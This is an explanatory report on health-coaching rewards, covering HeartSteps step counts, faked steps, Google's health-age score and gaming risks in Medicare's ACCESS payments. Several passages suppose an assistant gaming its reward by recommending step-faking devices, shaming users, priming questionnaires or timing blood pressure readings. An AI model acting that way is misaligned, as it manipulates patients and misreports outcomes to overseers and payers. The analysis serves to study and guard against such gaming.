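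A later trial followed 91 users. They used only the tracker for the first week, and in the second week the app sent suggestions with a fixed probability. After that, the algorithm decided when to send them. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether the algorithm had learned anything about individuals or only appeared to have done so by chance. For 17 of the 63 users with enough usable data, the algorithm had predicted on at least 90% of days that sending a suggestion would help. The researchers then reran the algorithm in 500 simulated trials in which suggestions had no effect on anyone, and none produced as many as 17 such users.

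The algorithm also seems to have learned to favour times of day when a person's activity was fairly regular. The team had expected app use to be informative too, but the apparent patterns in it were no more common than chance would produce. Overall, the results are decent evidence that the algorithm found real differences in how people respond. They don't show that learning made anyone walk more, because no group stayed on the fixed probability for comparison.

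The programme has continued with longer trials. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59 participants used version two for six months, 60 used version three for nine months, and 79 used version four for twelve months. The study uses these data to build simulated users for testing future algorithms, and does not estimate how much the app increased walking.

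### Faking steps

Step counts are objective but easy to fake. Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015), in *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, paid 14 people to fool a phone that classified them as sitting or walking. Participants tried to register as walking while seated and as sitting while walking. They earned $2 for each success, and the phone beeped whenever it detected their real activity, so they could adjust their technique. Most shook the phone, while others put it in a pocket and moved their legs or torso.

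On the first attempt, four people failed to fool the phone, and most of the others fooled it more than 95% of the time. After each success, the researchers retrained the classifier on the faked movements and asked the person to try again, and within a few rounds everyone failed.

They then tested whether training a classifier on some people's faked movements helps it recognize what another person is really doing when they cheat. A classifier trained only on the normal movements of 13 people identified a fourteenth person's true activity 47% of the time when that person cheated, slightly worse than guessing. Adding the 13 people's faked movements raised this to 84%, without making the classifier noticeably less accurate on honest activity. With training data from only one person, accuracy rose from 38% to 59%.

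The better classifier did less well at detecting fake walking, the kind of cheating that matters for a step reward. It correctly identified sitting about 75% of the time, so about a quarter of the faked walking still passed. It also can't identify whose movement it is measuring. Saeb conceded in Northwestern University's press release, *Nearly cheat-proof smartphone knows if you're faking activity* (2016), that the system can't detect when someone attaches the tracker to a dog. One Fitbit user's dog logged 3,000 steps in a workweek step challenge, according to Fortune (2016). Other users reported getting steps from playing the piano and whisking batter.

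When step counts bring rewards or status, some people buy machines to fake them. Sixth Tone's *The Gadget That Boosts Your Step Count While You Nap* describes devices sold in China for 20 to 60 yuan (about $3 to $9) that swing a phone to imitate walking. Sellers promised 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour, and one leading seller had completed over 25,000 sales in 30 days. Apps from Ant Financial and Ping An Insurance rewarded steps with coupons or charitable donations, and some insurers offer discounts to active customers. But some buyers were students whose university had set a target of 10,000 steps a day, and others wanted to top their friends' rankings and display a favourite actress on the ranking page. CBS New York's *Fitness Tracker Users Turn To Creative Hacks To Increase Step Counts* describes people attaching trackers to metronomes and bicycle wheels, but acknowledges that the number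 of people who cheat is unknown.

HeartSteps is less exposed to faked steps because the reward goes to the algorithm, not the walker. A participant who fakes steps at random moments adds noise but doesn't bias the algorithm towards sending suggestions or withholding them. However, someone who waved their wrist after each suggestion would make the algorithm overestimate how much suggestions increase walking. Randomising when suggestions are sent wouldn't correct this, because the suggestions would cause the extra recorded steps.

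The first trial also counted steps with Google Fit on participants' phones. These counts were consistently lower than the wristband's but followed a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the results depended on one device's errors. A participant could still cheat by shaking both devices.

### Why fixed messages are safer

The HeartSteps algorithm only chooses whether to send a suggestion, and people on the research team decided what sort of things the suggestions say. It therefore cannot discover a lie that increases step counts or persuade someone to shake their phone. If the algorithm went badly wrong, it could annoy users with too many activity suggestions, but its probability limit would keep the average to at most four a day.

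An assistant trained on the same reward, but free to write its own messages, would have far more ways to increase it. Suppose a person normally takes 250 steps in half an hour. A walking suggestion that adds 24% raises the reward by about 0.2. A machine that swings the phone could record 3,000 steps in that time and raise the reward by about 2.5. Recommending the machine would therefore produce a higher average reward than suggesting a walk, even if only one user in ten followed the advice. The assistant could also get people to walk more by shaming them about their weight or exaggerating their risk of a heart attack.

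Whether training would find such messages depends on how often the assistant tries them and how people respond. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to manipulate a susceptible 2% of simulated users, so it would be unwise to assume that training wouldn't find them. HeartSteps shows that a step reward can be fairly harmless when researchers have removed nearly every harmful action in advance, but it doesn't show that the reward is safe when those actions are available.

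A developer could add a similar safeguard by making an assistant choose from messages that people have checked. But then it could not discuss a new knee problem or help plan a walk around someone's night shifts. The restriction may have contributed to the fading in the first trial, if people grew bored with similar suggestions. A more promising compromise would be to use step counts to train only the timing of reminders, and to train the conversation another way. This would preserve much of the protection but give up most of the hoped-for benefit of rewarding advice by its results.

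Even fixed messages can be unsafe. A usually harmless suggestion to take a walk can reach someone with a sprained ankle, because the algorithm's state doesn't include pain.

### What half an hour of steps misses

Some of the extra steps may come from walks people would have taken later anyway. If a suggestion at noon leads someone to take a one o'clock walk early, the algorithm receives a reward although the day's total hasn't changed. Counting steps over a whole day would address this, but other events in the day would make the effect of one message harder to detect. In the first trial, the researchers used the next day's total to judge a separate feature that helped people plan their activity the evening before.

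Steps are also a poor measure of other exercise. Swimming or lifting weights may add few steps or none, so the algorithm could treat someone who swims after a suggestion as having ignored it. A composite such as Google's health age, which also draws on sleep and heart rate, might capture more of that effort. For participants with raised blood pressure, blood pressure would measure the benefit more directly, and Medicare's ACCESS programme pays for improvements in it. But blood pressure changes too slowly to show which of five daily messages helped.

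An injury may appear in the data only as a later fall in steps. The algorithm models a message's future effects only through dosage, so it can't attribute that fall to an earlier suggestion to walk on a sore knee. It would be more likely to lower its estimate of how well suggestions work, and might then send fewer, which is the right response but comes after the person has been hurt.

Step counts also leave out enjoyment, which may determine whether someone is still walking next year. The researchers have begun to address this. Some features of the current version aim to improve how people feel about physical activity, according to the registration reproduced by DecenTrialz, which describes a three-month pilot with 60 heart patients. Gazi and colleagues list such feelings among the possible rewards for HeartSteps, alongside step counts and use of the app.

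Rewarding the algorithm for how people feel would mean relying on self-report again. This is less risky than it would be for a chatbot, because the messages are fixed and the algorithm can't flatter people into giving better answers. Rewarding it for app use seems harder to justify, because someone who has made walking a habit may no longer need to open the app.

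## Google's health age, a coaching target built from sleep, heart rate and activity

In November 2026, researchers at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles proposed a broader target than step counts. *Coachable Health Age* combines several fitness tracker readings into a single age, so a 50-year-old with good readings might have a health age of 47. Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) also built software that searches for habit changes that should lower this age. The software gives the best options to a language model, which writes a 12-week coaching plan.

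### From readings to years

The four main inputs are resting heart rate, daily steps, hours of sleep and weekly *Active Zone Minutes*, Fitbit's count of time spent exercising with a raised heart rate. For each one, the researchers took *hazard ratios* from published studies. A hazard ratio compares how quickly a disease appears in two groups. A ratio of 1.20 for people who sleep five hours rather than six means that they develop the disease at a 20% higher rate. The formula adds up the logarithms of these ratios and converts the total into years:

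health age = actual age + (1/G) × Σ wᵢ log(HRᵢ)

G is 0.1 because the risk of death rises by roughly 10% with each year of age. The weights wᵢ reduce double counting, since people who walk more also tend to log more active minutes. The table gives the effect of some typical readings after weighting.

| Input | Weight | Adds nothing at | Effect on health age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | 0.71 | 60 beats a minute or lower | +0.5 years at 70, +2.0 at 90 |
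| Daily steps | 0.48 | 8,000 | +2.4 years at 4,000, −0.6 at 9,000 or more |
| Sleep | 0.88 | 6 to 9 hours | +1.6 years at 5 hours, +2.6 at 10 |
| Active Zone Minutes | 0.70 | under 115 a week | −1.9 years at 245, −2.7 at 500 or more |

Lee and colleagues give the example of a 29-year-old who walks 9,000 steps a day, sleeps seven hours, logs 420 active minutes a week and has a resting heart rate of 60. Heart rate and sleep contribute nothing. Steps contribute 0.4773 × log(0.88), or −0.061, and active minutes contribute 0.6950 × (−0.344), or −0.239. Dividing the total of −0.300 by 0.1 gives −3.0 years, so this person's health age is 26.

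That doesn't mean the person will live three years longer. The hazard ratios come from separate studies of heart failure, diabetes and cardiovascular disease, while G describes the risk of death. The sum, expressed in years only for convenience, is a reasonable way to rank habits.

Three optional inputs can affect the health age more than the main four: cardiorespiratory fitness, sleep regularity, and a prediction, based partly on tracker data, of whether the person has insulin resistance. If the midpoint of a person's sleep typically varies by two hours, the formula adds 7.5 years. A positive prediction of insulin resistance adds 6.9 years and a negative one adds nothing, so a trivial change in the readings of someone near the threshold could lower their health age by almost seven years.

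### Forecasts and plans

To plan ahead, the software has to predict what new habits would do to a person's readings. Lee and colleagues trained a model called SensorWM for this on 2.28 million weeks of data from about 97,000 people. It treats steps, sleep duration and minutes of cardio exercise as *actions* that people can choose. Other readings, such as resting heart rate and breathing rate, describe the *state* of the body. The model compresses each week's state into a list of 128 numbers, z, and predicts the next week's list:

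zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + g(zₜ, aₜ)(zₜ − zₜ₋₁)

The last bracket is the change since the previous week. The function g, learned from the data, uses the current state and the week's actions, a, to determine how far and in what direction that change continues. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, up to week 12. To compare plans, the researchers keep the starting point the same and change the actions.

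If a person's state were identical in two successive weeks, the bracketed term in the equation would be zero, and the model would predict no change in the body under any plan, even one that doubled their exercise. Real readings always differ a little, but the predicted benefit of a new habit still depends on what happened to change between two particular weeks.

An optimiser then compares each plan with a forecast in which the person changes nothing:

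score = (health age with no change − health age under the plan) / (1 + effort)

To calculate effort, the optimiser divides the change in each action by the standard deviation of that person's past behaviour, squares it and adds up the three figures. If someone's daily steps have a standard deviation of 1,500, an extra 1,500 steps a day has an effort of 1, and an extra 3,000 has an effort of 4. If these plans lowered health age by one and two years, they would score 0.5 and 0.4, so the optimiser would choose the easier plan. For one participant, it chose a plan with a forecast gain of 1.3 years although the largest available gain was 6.7.

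When the gain is proportional to the change, the score is highest at an effort of exactly 1, however unhealthy the person is. The size of the recommended change therefore depends on how much their habits have varied. This makes sense for someone who walks to work on some days and drives on others, but it is a worse guide for someone with a chronic illness, whose steps vary because they have good and bad days.

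The software drops plans with a forecast gain below 0.1 years, caps sleep targets at nine hours and limits plans to what the person has managed before. It sends at most three options to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which may recommend more sleep or exercise but not "a lower heart rate", because people can't act on that directly.

The system uses an indicator as its target for planning. The researchers trained SensorWM to predict readings, and they gave the language model forecasts and instructions without training it further. They trained no model on what later happened to people who received advice, so the coach could not learn which messages lower the indicator. The optimiser can still exploit forecast errors, because it picks the plan with the best forecast, which will often be one whose benefits SensorWM has overestimated.

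Another health coach comes slightly closer to learning from rewards. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) scored the coach's replies on user ratings and an objective component, which mainly recorded whether its tools had worked, for example whether it had produced a chart with labelled axes. From the logs of seven students, they estimated that using a tool in every reply would raise the average combined score but sharply lower satisfaction among users with low health literacy and high confidence. Seven users are too few to settle this. The study did not train the language model or measure anyone's health.

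### Evidence from records and reviewers

Lee and colleagues compared health age with two existing measures of heart and metabolic health in 2,780 people. One was a modified version of Life's Essential 8, the American Heart Association's score for cardiovascular health. The other was a metabolic score based on body mass index, blood pressure, blood sugar and blood fats. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

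| Measure | With Life's Essential 8 | With the metabolic score |
|---|---|---|
| Coachable Health Age | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| PhenoAge, based on blood tests and actual age | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| A language model's estimate from tracker data | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| A model trained to predict actual age from tracker data | 0.14 | 0.05 or less |

The first column overstates health age's advantage, because two of the seven parts of the modified Life's Essential 8 are sleep and active minutes from the same trackers. The metabolic score shares none of health age's four main inputs, and health age predicts it only slightly better than PhenoAge does. That is still a decent result for a wristband, because PhenoAge and the metabolic score both include blood sugar. The average gap between health age and actual age also varied with how people rated their own health, from about zero for those who called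 it excellent to over 11 years for those who called it poor.

The researchers tested whether health age predicts disease using records from All of Us, a US research programme. They followed 18,423 people who began without high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease. After eight years, an estimated 82.4% of those whose health age was no higher than their actual age were still free of all three, compared with 79.3% of the rest. Adding health age to a prediction based on age, sex and body mass index improved it very slightly. The C-index, which is roughly the chance of correctly picking which of two people will fall ill first, rose from 0.649 to 0.654.

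Each extra year of health age was associated with about 2% more risk, much less than the 10% in the formula but about the same as for an extra year of actual age in that analysis. The researchers could learn little about the heart-rate input because they had to use each day's lowest heart rate instead of a proper resting rate. Those lowest rates averaged 55 beats per minute, which is below the level where the penalty starts.

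SensorWM's forecasts had an average R² of 0.664 across 20 signals, where 1 would mean a perfect forecast. For resting heart rate it reached 0.877, compared with 0.705 for simply repeating the last reading. For body mass index, repeating the last reading was perfect, and SensorWM did slightly worse. The researchers gave the model people's actual behaviour in the later weeks, so the result shows that it can work out bodily readings from known habits, but not that it can predict what happens when advice changes those habits.

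Five lifestyle coaches each compared two plans for each of 49 people, one written with the forecasts and one from the tracker history alone. They preferred the forecast-based plan in 71.4% of the 245 comparisons. But two coaches chose it 90% and 98% of the time, while the other three chose it between 53% and 59% of the time, so another five coaches might well have produced a quite different average.

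The comparison also can't show that the forecasts were any good, because plans with invented figures might have been rated just as highly. The language model was instructed to contrast the person's future with and without new habits only when it wrote the forecast-based plans. The coaches' ratings differed most on this contrast, which they found in 73.5% of the forecast-based plans and 5.7% of the others.

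Five doctors judged the intensity of nearly all the plans safe, but some doubted that the numbers were realistic. For inactive, overweight people who slept too little, they found 76% of the forecast-based plans biologically plausible, compared with 82% of the others. One wrote that losing four or five years of health age in 12 weeks was unlikely "in a severely deconditioned patient". Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote the plans, also judged 2,613 pairs of them and gave 98% of its votes to the forecast-based ones. This is weak evidence for those plans, since the human coaches were much more divided.

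The researchers used only past data, and none of the people in it received a coaching plan, so nobody yet knows whether the coaching makes people healthier, or even lowers their health age. Lee and colleagues note that earlier trials of telling people their "heart age" or "lung age" had inconsistent results, although some improved behaviour, including quitting smoking.

### A score designed to move

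One of the researchers' seven requirements for a health age is that it be *movable*, meaning that it can change within a person over the period of coaching, since a number that never changes can't guide anyone. But a number that changes easily with better habits may also change with things that do nothing for health, including the faked steps that can fool HeartSteps. A beta blocker, a common heart drug, might lower a person's resting heart rate from 90 to 70, which would take about 1.5 years off their health age without making them any fitter.

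Health age also changes considerably without an assistant. Lee and colleagues observed 1,464 Fitbit users for two years. Relative to their actual age, 549 became at least a year younger and 511 became at least a year older. An assistant rewarded for every user who improved by a year could have earned the reward for 38% of these people without having any effect. Rewarding only the change the assistant caused would avoid this, but because health age changes over weeks, each person would provide far less evidence of the assistant's effect than in HeartSteps.

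The formula limits some kinds of gaming. Steps stop counting at 9,000 a day and active minutes at 500 a week, so the four main inputs can put someone's health age at most 3.3 years below their actual age. However, SensorWM's forecasts partly undid this protection. Some plans advised people who slept too little, and already walked 10,000 to 14,000 steps a day, to walk even more. The formula gave no direct credit for the extra steps, but the researchers had left step targets uncapped because SensorWM could still predict that more steps would improve heart rate and active minutes. The lifestyle coaches thought these people needed to concentrate on sleep.

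Such predictions may be wrong because SensorWM learned from people's ordinary lives. When people have flu, they walk less and their heart rate rises, and both return to normal afterwards. Data that include many such illnesses will link extra steps to a lower heart rate even if walking has no effect on it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that illness, medication, diet and stress could distort the forecasts, which describe associations, not the effects of changing a habit.

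The published hazard ratios can mislead in the same way. People who sleep for less than six hours have more heart disease, but pain or shift work might be shortening their sleep and also damaging their health. Short sleep predicts disease either way, but helping someone sleep longer reduces their risk only to the extent that short sleep was causing it.

Suppose that, for the same effort, more sleep would lower someone's health age by 2 years and more walking would lower it by 1.2. Suppose also that 20% of the link between sleep and disease is causal, and 80% of the link between walking and disease. The real benefits would be 0.4 years for sleep and 0.96 for walking, but the optimiser would recommend sleep. These figures are invented, but choosing plans by their forecast gain will tend to favour habits whose benefits are overstated in the data. More data of the same kind would not correct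 this. Randomised trials of each habit could, but they would have to run for years because the diseases are slow to appear.

### Sleep as a test case

Laboratories measure sleep with scalp electrodes, which detect the brain activity that distinguishes it from wakefulness. Wrist trackers infer sleep from movement and pulse. They are generally good at recognising sleep, but they often count quiet wakefulness as sleep because a person lying still produces similar readings whether awake or asleep. A trial protocol, *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, reports that some trackers match the wrist monitors used in research. But those monitors also rely on movement, so both devices can make the same error.

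This error can hide insomnia completely. If someone spends eight hours in bed but sleeps for only five, the lost sleep should add 1.6 years to their health age. But if the tracker counts half of the three hours they spend lying still awake as sleep, it records 6.5 hours and the penalty disappears. An assistant could also increase recorded sleep by telling people to go to bed earlier, even if they spent the extra time awake.

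Watching the number may itself disturb sleep. In *Orthosomnia* (2017), Baron and co-authors described patients who sought treatment because their trackers had recorded too little sleep, or too much light or restless sleep. The name comes from orthorexia, an unhealthy preoccupation with healthy eating. Pham (2026), in a review also titled *Orthosomnia*, suggests that monitoring sleep and working at it can keep people awake, because sleep depends partly on not trying.

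The evidence for this harm is thin. The 2017 study described only three cases, according to *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia*. A study of runners in the 2016 London Marathon, *Sleep Health, Individual Characteristics, Lifestyle Factors, and Marathon Completion Time*, found that those using sleep trackers were less satisfied with their sleep. But people who already sleep badly may be more likely to buy a tracker, and the researchers think the devices then available probably gave inaccurate feedback. Other studies have linked trackers to better sleep, as *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions Associated With the Use of Sleep* notes.

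Experiments with false feedback can separate the effect of a score from the effect of the sleep it describes. In a pilot study, *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, healthy sleepers received a good or poor score supposedly based on their own sleep diaries. Those given a poor score were no more anxious, had no more active minds before sleep, and did not report sleeping worse. A single bad score therefore seems fairly harmless to people who sleep well, but daily scores could affect people with insomnia differently. The insomnia trial protocol cites evidence that different feedback can lead to different symptoms, and warns that comparisons with other people's sleep may increase anxiety.

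Rewarding longer sleep can also conflict with treatment. In *sleep restriction therapy*, a standard treatment for insomnia, the therapist limits the patient's time in bed to roughly the number of hours they have been sleeping. Patients often sleep less at first, but the restriction makes them sleepier, so they spend less of the night awake. As their sleep becomes more continuous, the therapist gradually extends their time in bed.

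Suppose a patient spends 8.5 hours a night in bed but sleeps for only six. Treatment limits their time in bed to six hours, and in the first week they sleep for 5.25 hours a night. Two months later, they spend seven hours in bed and sleep for 6.5. Even with a perfect tracker, the formula would add 1.2 years to the patient's health age in the first week and remove them by the end, because it scores six and 6.5 hours of sleep the same. A reward based on health age would therefore penalize the treatment if measured in the first week and give it no credit if measured in the last, even though the patient now lies awake for half an hour a night instead of 2.5 hours.

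*Sleep efficiency*, the share of time in bed that a person spends asleep, would capture this improvement, since it rises from 71% to 93%. But it depends on detecting wakefulness, which trackers do worst. An assistant could also raise it by getting a good sleeper to spend less time in bed. Clinicians diagnose insomnia largely from patients' own accounts of their nights and how they feel the next day, so even a perfect recording of sleep would not replace asking them.

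## Medicare's ACCESS programme, which pays by blood pressure, blood tests and questionnaires

So far, health age has only helped to choose plans, and nobody has earned anything when a person's score improved. But since 5 July 2026, the US government has based part of its payments to some health companies on their patients' recorded results. The programme, called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), is a ten-year trial within Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities.

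Medicare normally pays for particular services, such as a consultation or an X-ray. That suits a clinic better than a company whose app checks in with patients every day. Sutton and Shiff (2025), in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, argue that paying this way can limit innovation and increase costs. They work for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Under ACCESS, CMS offers a company a fixed amount to manage a patient's condition for a year and lets it choose the method. The company earns the full amount only if enough of its patients reach health targets.

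*New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) lists online medical practices, makers of wearable devices and app developers among the companies. Some rely heavily on AI. Counsel Health (2026), which calls itself "AI-native", plans to start treating ACCESS patients in early 2027. The payments go to the companies, but a company could use the same patient results as a reward when training an assistant.

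The rules come mainly from two CMS documents, *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* and the later *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, which applies until the end of 2027. The programme has four tracks, and the table shows the most a company can receive per patient per year.

| Track | Qualifying conditions | First year | Later years |
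|---|---|---|---|
| Early heart and metabolic | High blood pressure, or two of: abnormal cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Heart and metabolic | Diabetes, moderate kidney disease or diseased arteries | $420 | $210 |
| Pain | Chronic muscle or joint pain | $180 | None |
| Behavioural health | Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

The payment doesn't have to cover drugs or laboratory tests, which other providers bill to Medicare separately. But $180 a year is $15 a month, which buys little of a therapist's time. CMS intends the low rates to make companies use technology efficiently, so they will probably use software for much of their conversation with patients.

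### What counts as a success

For each patient, the company records a *baseline* at the start and a final result after about 12 months. For most measures, it is enough to meet either a control target, which is a fixed level, or an improvement target, which is a change from the patient's own baseline.

| Measure | Control target | Improvement target |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) | Below 130 mm Hg | Fall of 15 mm Hg |
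| Weight | Body mass index below 30, with no more than 5% weight gain | Loss of 5% |
| HbA1c, a blood test of average sugar levels, for people with diabetes | Below 7.5% | Fall of 1 percentage point |
| LDL cholesterol, for people with abnormal blood fats | Below 100 mg/dL, or 70 with diseased arteries | Fall of 30 mg/dL |
| PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire | Below 10, if the baseline was below 10 | Fall of 5 points, if the baseline was 10 or more |
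| GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire | Below 10, if the baseline was below 10 | Fall of 4 points, if the baseline was 10 or more |
| Disability from lower back pain, out of 100 | None | Fall of 8 points |

People with prediabetes only have to keep their HbA1c below 6.5%. People with pain elsewhere in the body fill in other questionnaires, and everyone in the pain track also rates how intense their pain is from 0 to 10. A patient can still count as a success if that rating rises by up to two points. This makes some sense, because someone who starts walking and gardening again may hurt a little more and still be glad of the change.

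A patient counts as a success only if they meet every required target. Someone with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of four targets has only a 41% chance of meeting all four. In practice the chances are not independent, because a person who takes their blood pressure tablets probably takes their cholesterol tablets too. The rule is still much harder on people with several problems.

### What one more success is worth

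A company earns full payment if at least half of its patients are successes. Below that, the Request for Applications gives this formula, where a is the share of patients who succeed:

share of full payment = a / 0.5, but never less than 0.5

For a company with 100 first-year patients in the early heart and metabolic track, the full payment is $36,000. Medicare's share is 80%, or $28,800, and the patients owe the other $7,200, although the company may waive this for all of them. Medicare pays $2,400 a month until it has paid half its share, then withholds the other $14,400 until it knows the results.

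| Successes out of 100 | Share of full payment | Medicare pays |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | $14,400 |
| 25 | 50% | $14,400 |
| 40 | 80% | $23,040 |
| 50 | 100% | $28,800 |
| 80 | 100% | $28,800 |

Between 25 and 50 successes, each additional one earns the company $576, twice what Medicare pays for one patient for a year. Additional successes outside that range earn nothing. A company on course for 45 successes would therefore earn the most by focusing on the five other patients nearest to passing. One might be a woman whose blood pressure has fallen from 160 to 147 and needs to fall by another 2. Another might have met every target except cholesterol. The formula gives the company no financial reason to help a man who has no prospect of meeting the weight target, even if lower blood pressure would greatly reduce his risk of a stroke.

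These incentives are weaker in practice, because a company doesn't know in advance exactly how many patients will succeed. It also has reasons to go beyond 50, because CMS plans to publish each company's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, and to raise the threshold in later years of participation, according to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. CMS can also remove a company with very poor results. An assistant trained directly on the payment formula would not account for any of this unless its developer added it to the reward.

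### Blood pressure cuffs and questionnaires

In the two heart and metabolic tracks, CMS accepts almost no self-reported data. Blood pressure readings must come from a validated upper-arm cuff that transmits them with a time stamp, and nobody may enter them by hand. Blood tests must come from accredited laboratories or approved testing devices. The exception is weight, which patients may report from their own bathroom scales. A 90 kg patient has to lose 4.5 kg for a 5% loss, and if they reported that but had lost only 3 kg, CMS would find it hard to tell. Cuff readings are more reliable evidence, although, as with a step counter, CMS can't easily verify who used the device. A husband could use his wife's cuff on himself.

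The pain and behavioural health tracks depend entirely on what patients report. CMS chose its measures for their relevance, reliability, sensitivity to change and ease of collection, and probably no external measure of depression or pain would do well on all four. A scan of someone's back doesn't show how much it hurts. Step counts, prescriptions and visits to the doctor are recorded outside the conversation, but they change for many reasons besides pain or depression, and an assistant could influence them in harmful ways, for example by persuading people not to ask for drugs they need.

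The questionnaires also measure something closer to what patients want than blood pressure does. Someone whose blood pressure falls from 145 to 128 usually feels no different, and benefits only because a later stroke or heart attack becomes less likely. Someone whose depression score falls by ten points is less depressed, if the answers are honest. But unlike blood pressure, the answers are not verified, and they are the easiest of the measures to influence through conversation.

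An objective measurement can still be unsuitable as a target. CMS requires kidney tests for patients with diabetes or kidney disease but sets no target for the results, because kidney disease progresses differently from person to person and experts don't agree on a target. To meet this measure, a company only has to submit the baseline test. Rewarding later kidney function might have penalised companies for enrolling people whose kidneys were already failing fast.

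CMS collects one subjective rating that doesn't affect payment. At the end of treatment, patients in the pain and behavioural health tracks rate how much they have changed overall, from "very much improved" to "very much worse". Companies must submit the rating, but they have less reason to influence it because a better one earns them nothing. CMS will use it to check whether, say, a five-point fall in a depression score corresponds to a change that patients notice, and could adjust the target if it doesn't.

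The questionnaires that count towards payment have less protection. Each company gives them to its own patients, often through its own app. CMS forbids preselected answers and changes to the wording, order or layout, and it asks for screenshots of what patients see. But a chatbot could still ask about the worst days of the past fortnight just before the baseline questionnaire, and about recent progress just before the final one. It would be safer for CMS to send the questionnaires itself, at times the company can't predict. CMS is trying to provide its own software for two of the pain-track questionnaires, but companies would choose whether to use it and would still run it within their own apps.

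### Baselines that fall by themselves

Nobody has yet reported gaming in ACCESS. The possible kinds of gaming described here are inferences from the programme's rules. Only one, the clustering of blood pressure readings just below a target, has been seen elsewhere, in Britain.

The simplest opening requires no dishonesty. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so when a company enrols people who had high readings, some of them were having an unusually high day. Their next reading will tend to be lower without treatment. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and if nothing else changes, its average size is easy to calculate:

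expected later reading = m + r(b − m)

Here m is the group's average pressure, b is the patient's baseline, and r is the share of the variation in readings that comes from lasting differences between people rather than daily ups and downs.

Suppose that people's usual blood pressures average 140, with a standard deviation of 12, and that each person's readings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 8. Then r is 144 / (144 + 64), or 0.69. A patient with a baseline of 160 has an expected later reading of 154, and about 20% of such patients will show a fall of at least 15 without treatment. CMS originally planned to require a fall of only 10, which about 36% would have achieved untreated. The stricter target removes nearly half of these successes, but it also makes success through treatment harder.

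CMS requires each submitted blood pressure to be an average of at least three readings. This reduces the effect of one odd reading, but all three may be high if someone is anxious all morning. CMS has a separate rule for *white-coat hypertension*, in which a person's blood pressure rises only in front of a doctor. A company may enrol someone who says they have high blood pressure and then check with readings at home. If these show normal pressure without medication, and the person has no other qualifying condition, CMS removes them from the programme. A company that submits the normal readings may keep up to two months of payments, while one that hides them has to repay everything. This rule is sensible because it gives companies a financial reason to report honestly, even when they will lose a patient.

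Companies could also exploit the blood tests, because the baseline HbA1c for a patient with diabetes may be up to a year old. If a man's result was 9.2% eleven months ago and his own doctor has since brought it down to 8.1%, a company could submit the older, genuine result as the baseline. He would then have achieved the required fall of one point before the company had done anything. Allowing old tests spares patients another needle and saves Medicare the cost of repeating them, but CMS could prevent this misuse by requiring the most recent result.

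A more general answer would be to pay only for change that the care caused. CMS could estimate this, because it randomly assigns about 10% of the people who try to join a track to a control group that can't enter the track for 12 months. It does this before the company submits a baseline, so inflated baselines can't distort the comparison. But CMS will use the control group only to judge whether the programme as a whole improves health or saves money, so it will still pay companies for patients who would have improved anyway.

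### Choosing which reading to send

A company has up to 60 days to submit a patient's baseline, and the blood pressure in it may be up to 15 days old. The window for the final result is even longer. These windows give the company some choice of which day's reading to submit. Suppose a patient's usual pressure never changes, but readings vary from day to day as in the previous example. If the company takes readings on three days at the start and submits the highest, then takes readings on three days at the end and submits the lowest, the pressure will appear to fall by 13.5 points on average. About 40% of such patients would appear to achieve the 15-point fall, compared with 9% if the company took readings on one day at each end.

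An assistant could make a patient's blood pressure appear to improve without lying to anyone, by asking for the baseline reading on a stressful Monday and the final one after a quiet weekend. A tamper-proof cuff wouldn't prevent this, because every reading would be real. CMS can demand the cuff's records, which would reveal the unused readings, and it says it will look for suspicious patterns. Setting the day in advance, or averaging every reading from the final month, would be simpler.

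In 2004, Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework began to pay family doctors partly by the share of patients with high blood pressure whose latest reading was 150/90 or lower. *Blood pressure recording bias during a period when the Quality and Outcomes Framework was introduced* (Carey et al., 2009) found that recorded systolic pressures shifted from just above 150 to just below it. Patients' true pressures would not naturally cluster just below a payment threshold, so at least some of the shift probably came from how doctors took and recorded readings.

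Some doctors may have rounded down, and others may have repeated slightly high readings until one passed. Repeating a high reading is good practice, but repeating only the readings that fail lowers the recorded numbers without lowering anyone's blood pressure. ACCESS largely prevents rounding, because nobody types in the numbers, but it doesn't prevent selective repetition. CMS won't be able to detect this by looking for a cluster of readings just below 130, because the programme's improvement targets give many patients their own pass mark. It would have to compare each result with that patient's target.

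Companies can also choose when to report success. In the Request for Applications, CMS wanted final results at the end of the year, even for patients who met their targets earlier, to make sure the improvement lasted. Its later rules let companies submit final results up to 90 days early in the heart and metabolic tracks and up to 180 days early in the other two, and the success still counts if the patient then gets worse.

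This matters most for depression, which often comes and goes. A company could give a patient the questionnaire several times from the seventh month onwards and report the first score that passes. If the patient has an independent 30% chance of passing each time, three attempts raise the chance of at least one pass to 66%. CMS still collects later scores for audits and to evaluate the programme, so it will be able to see how many early successes were temporary, but those scores don't reduce the company's payment.

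### Patients who leave and patients who are hard to help

CMS counts patients who quit or stop responding as failures, so a company gains nothing by driving away those doing badly. It excludes only people who move away or become ineligible, for example by joining a private Medicare plan. This rule is probably the programme's best protection against selection, although a company also loses out when a patient leaves for reasons it can't control. The 50% threshold is partly meant to allow for that.

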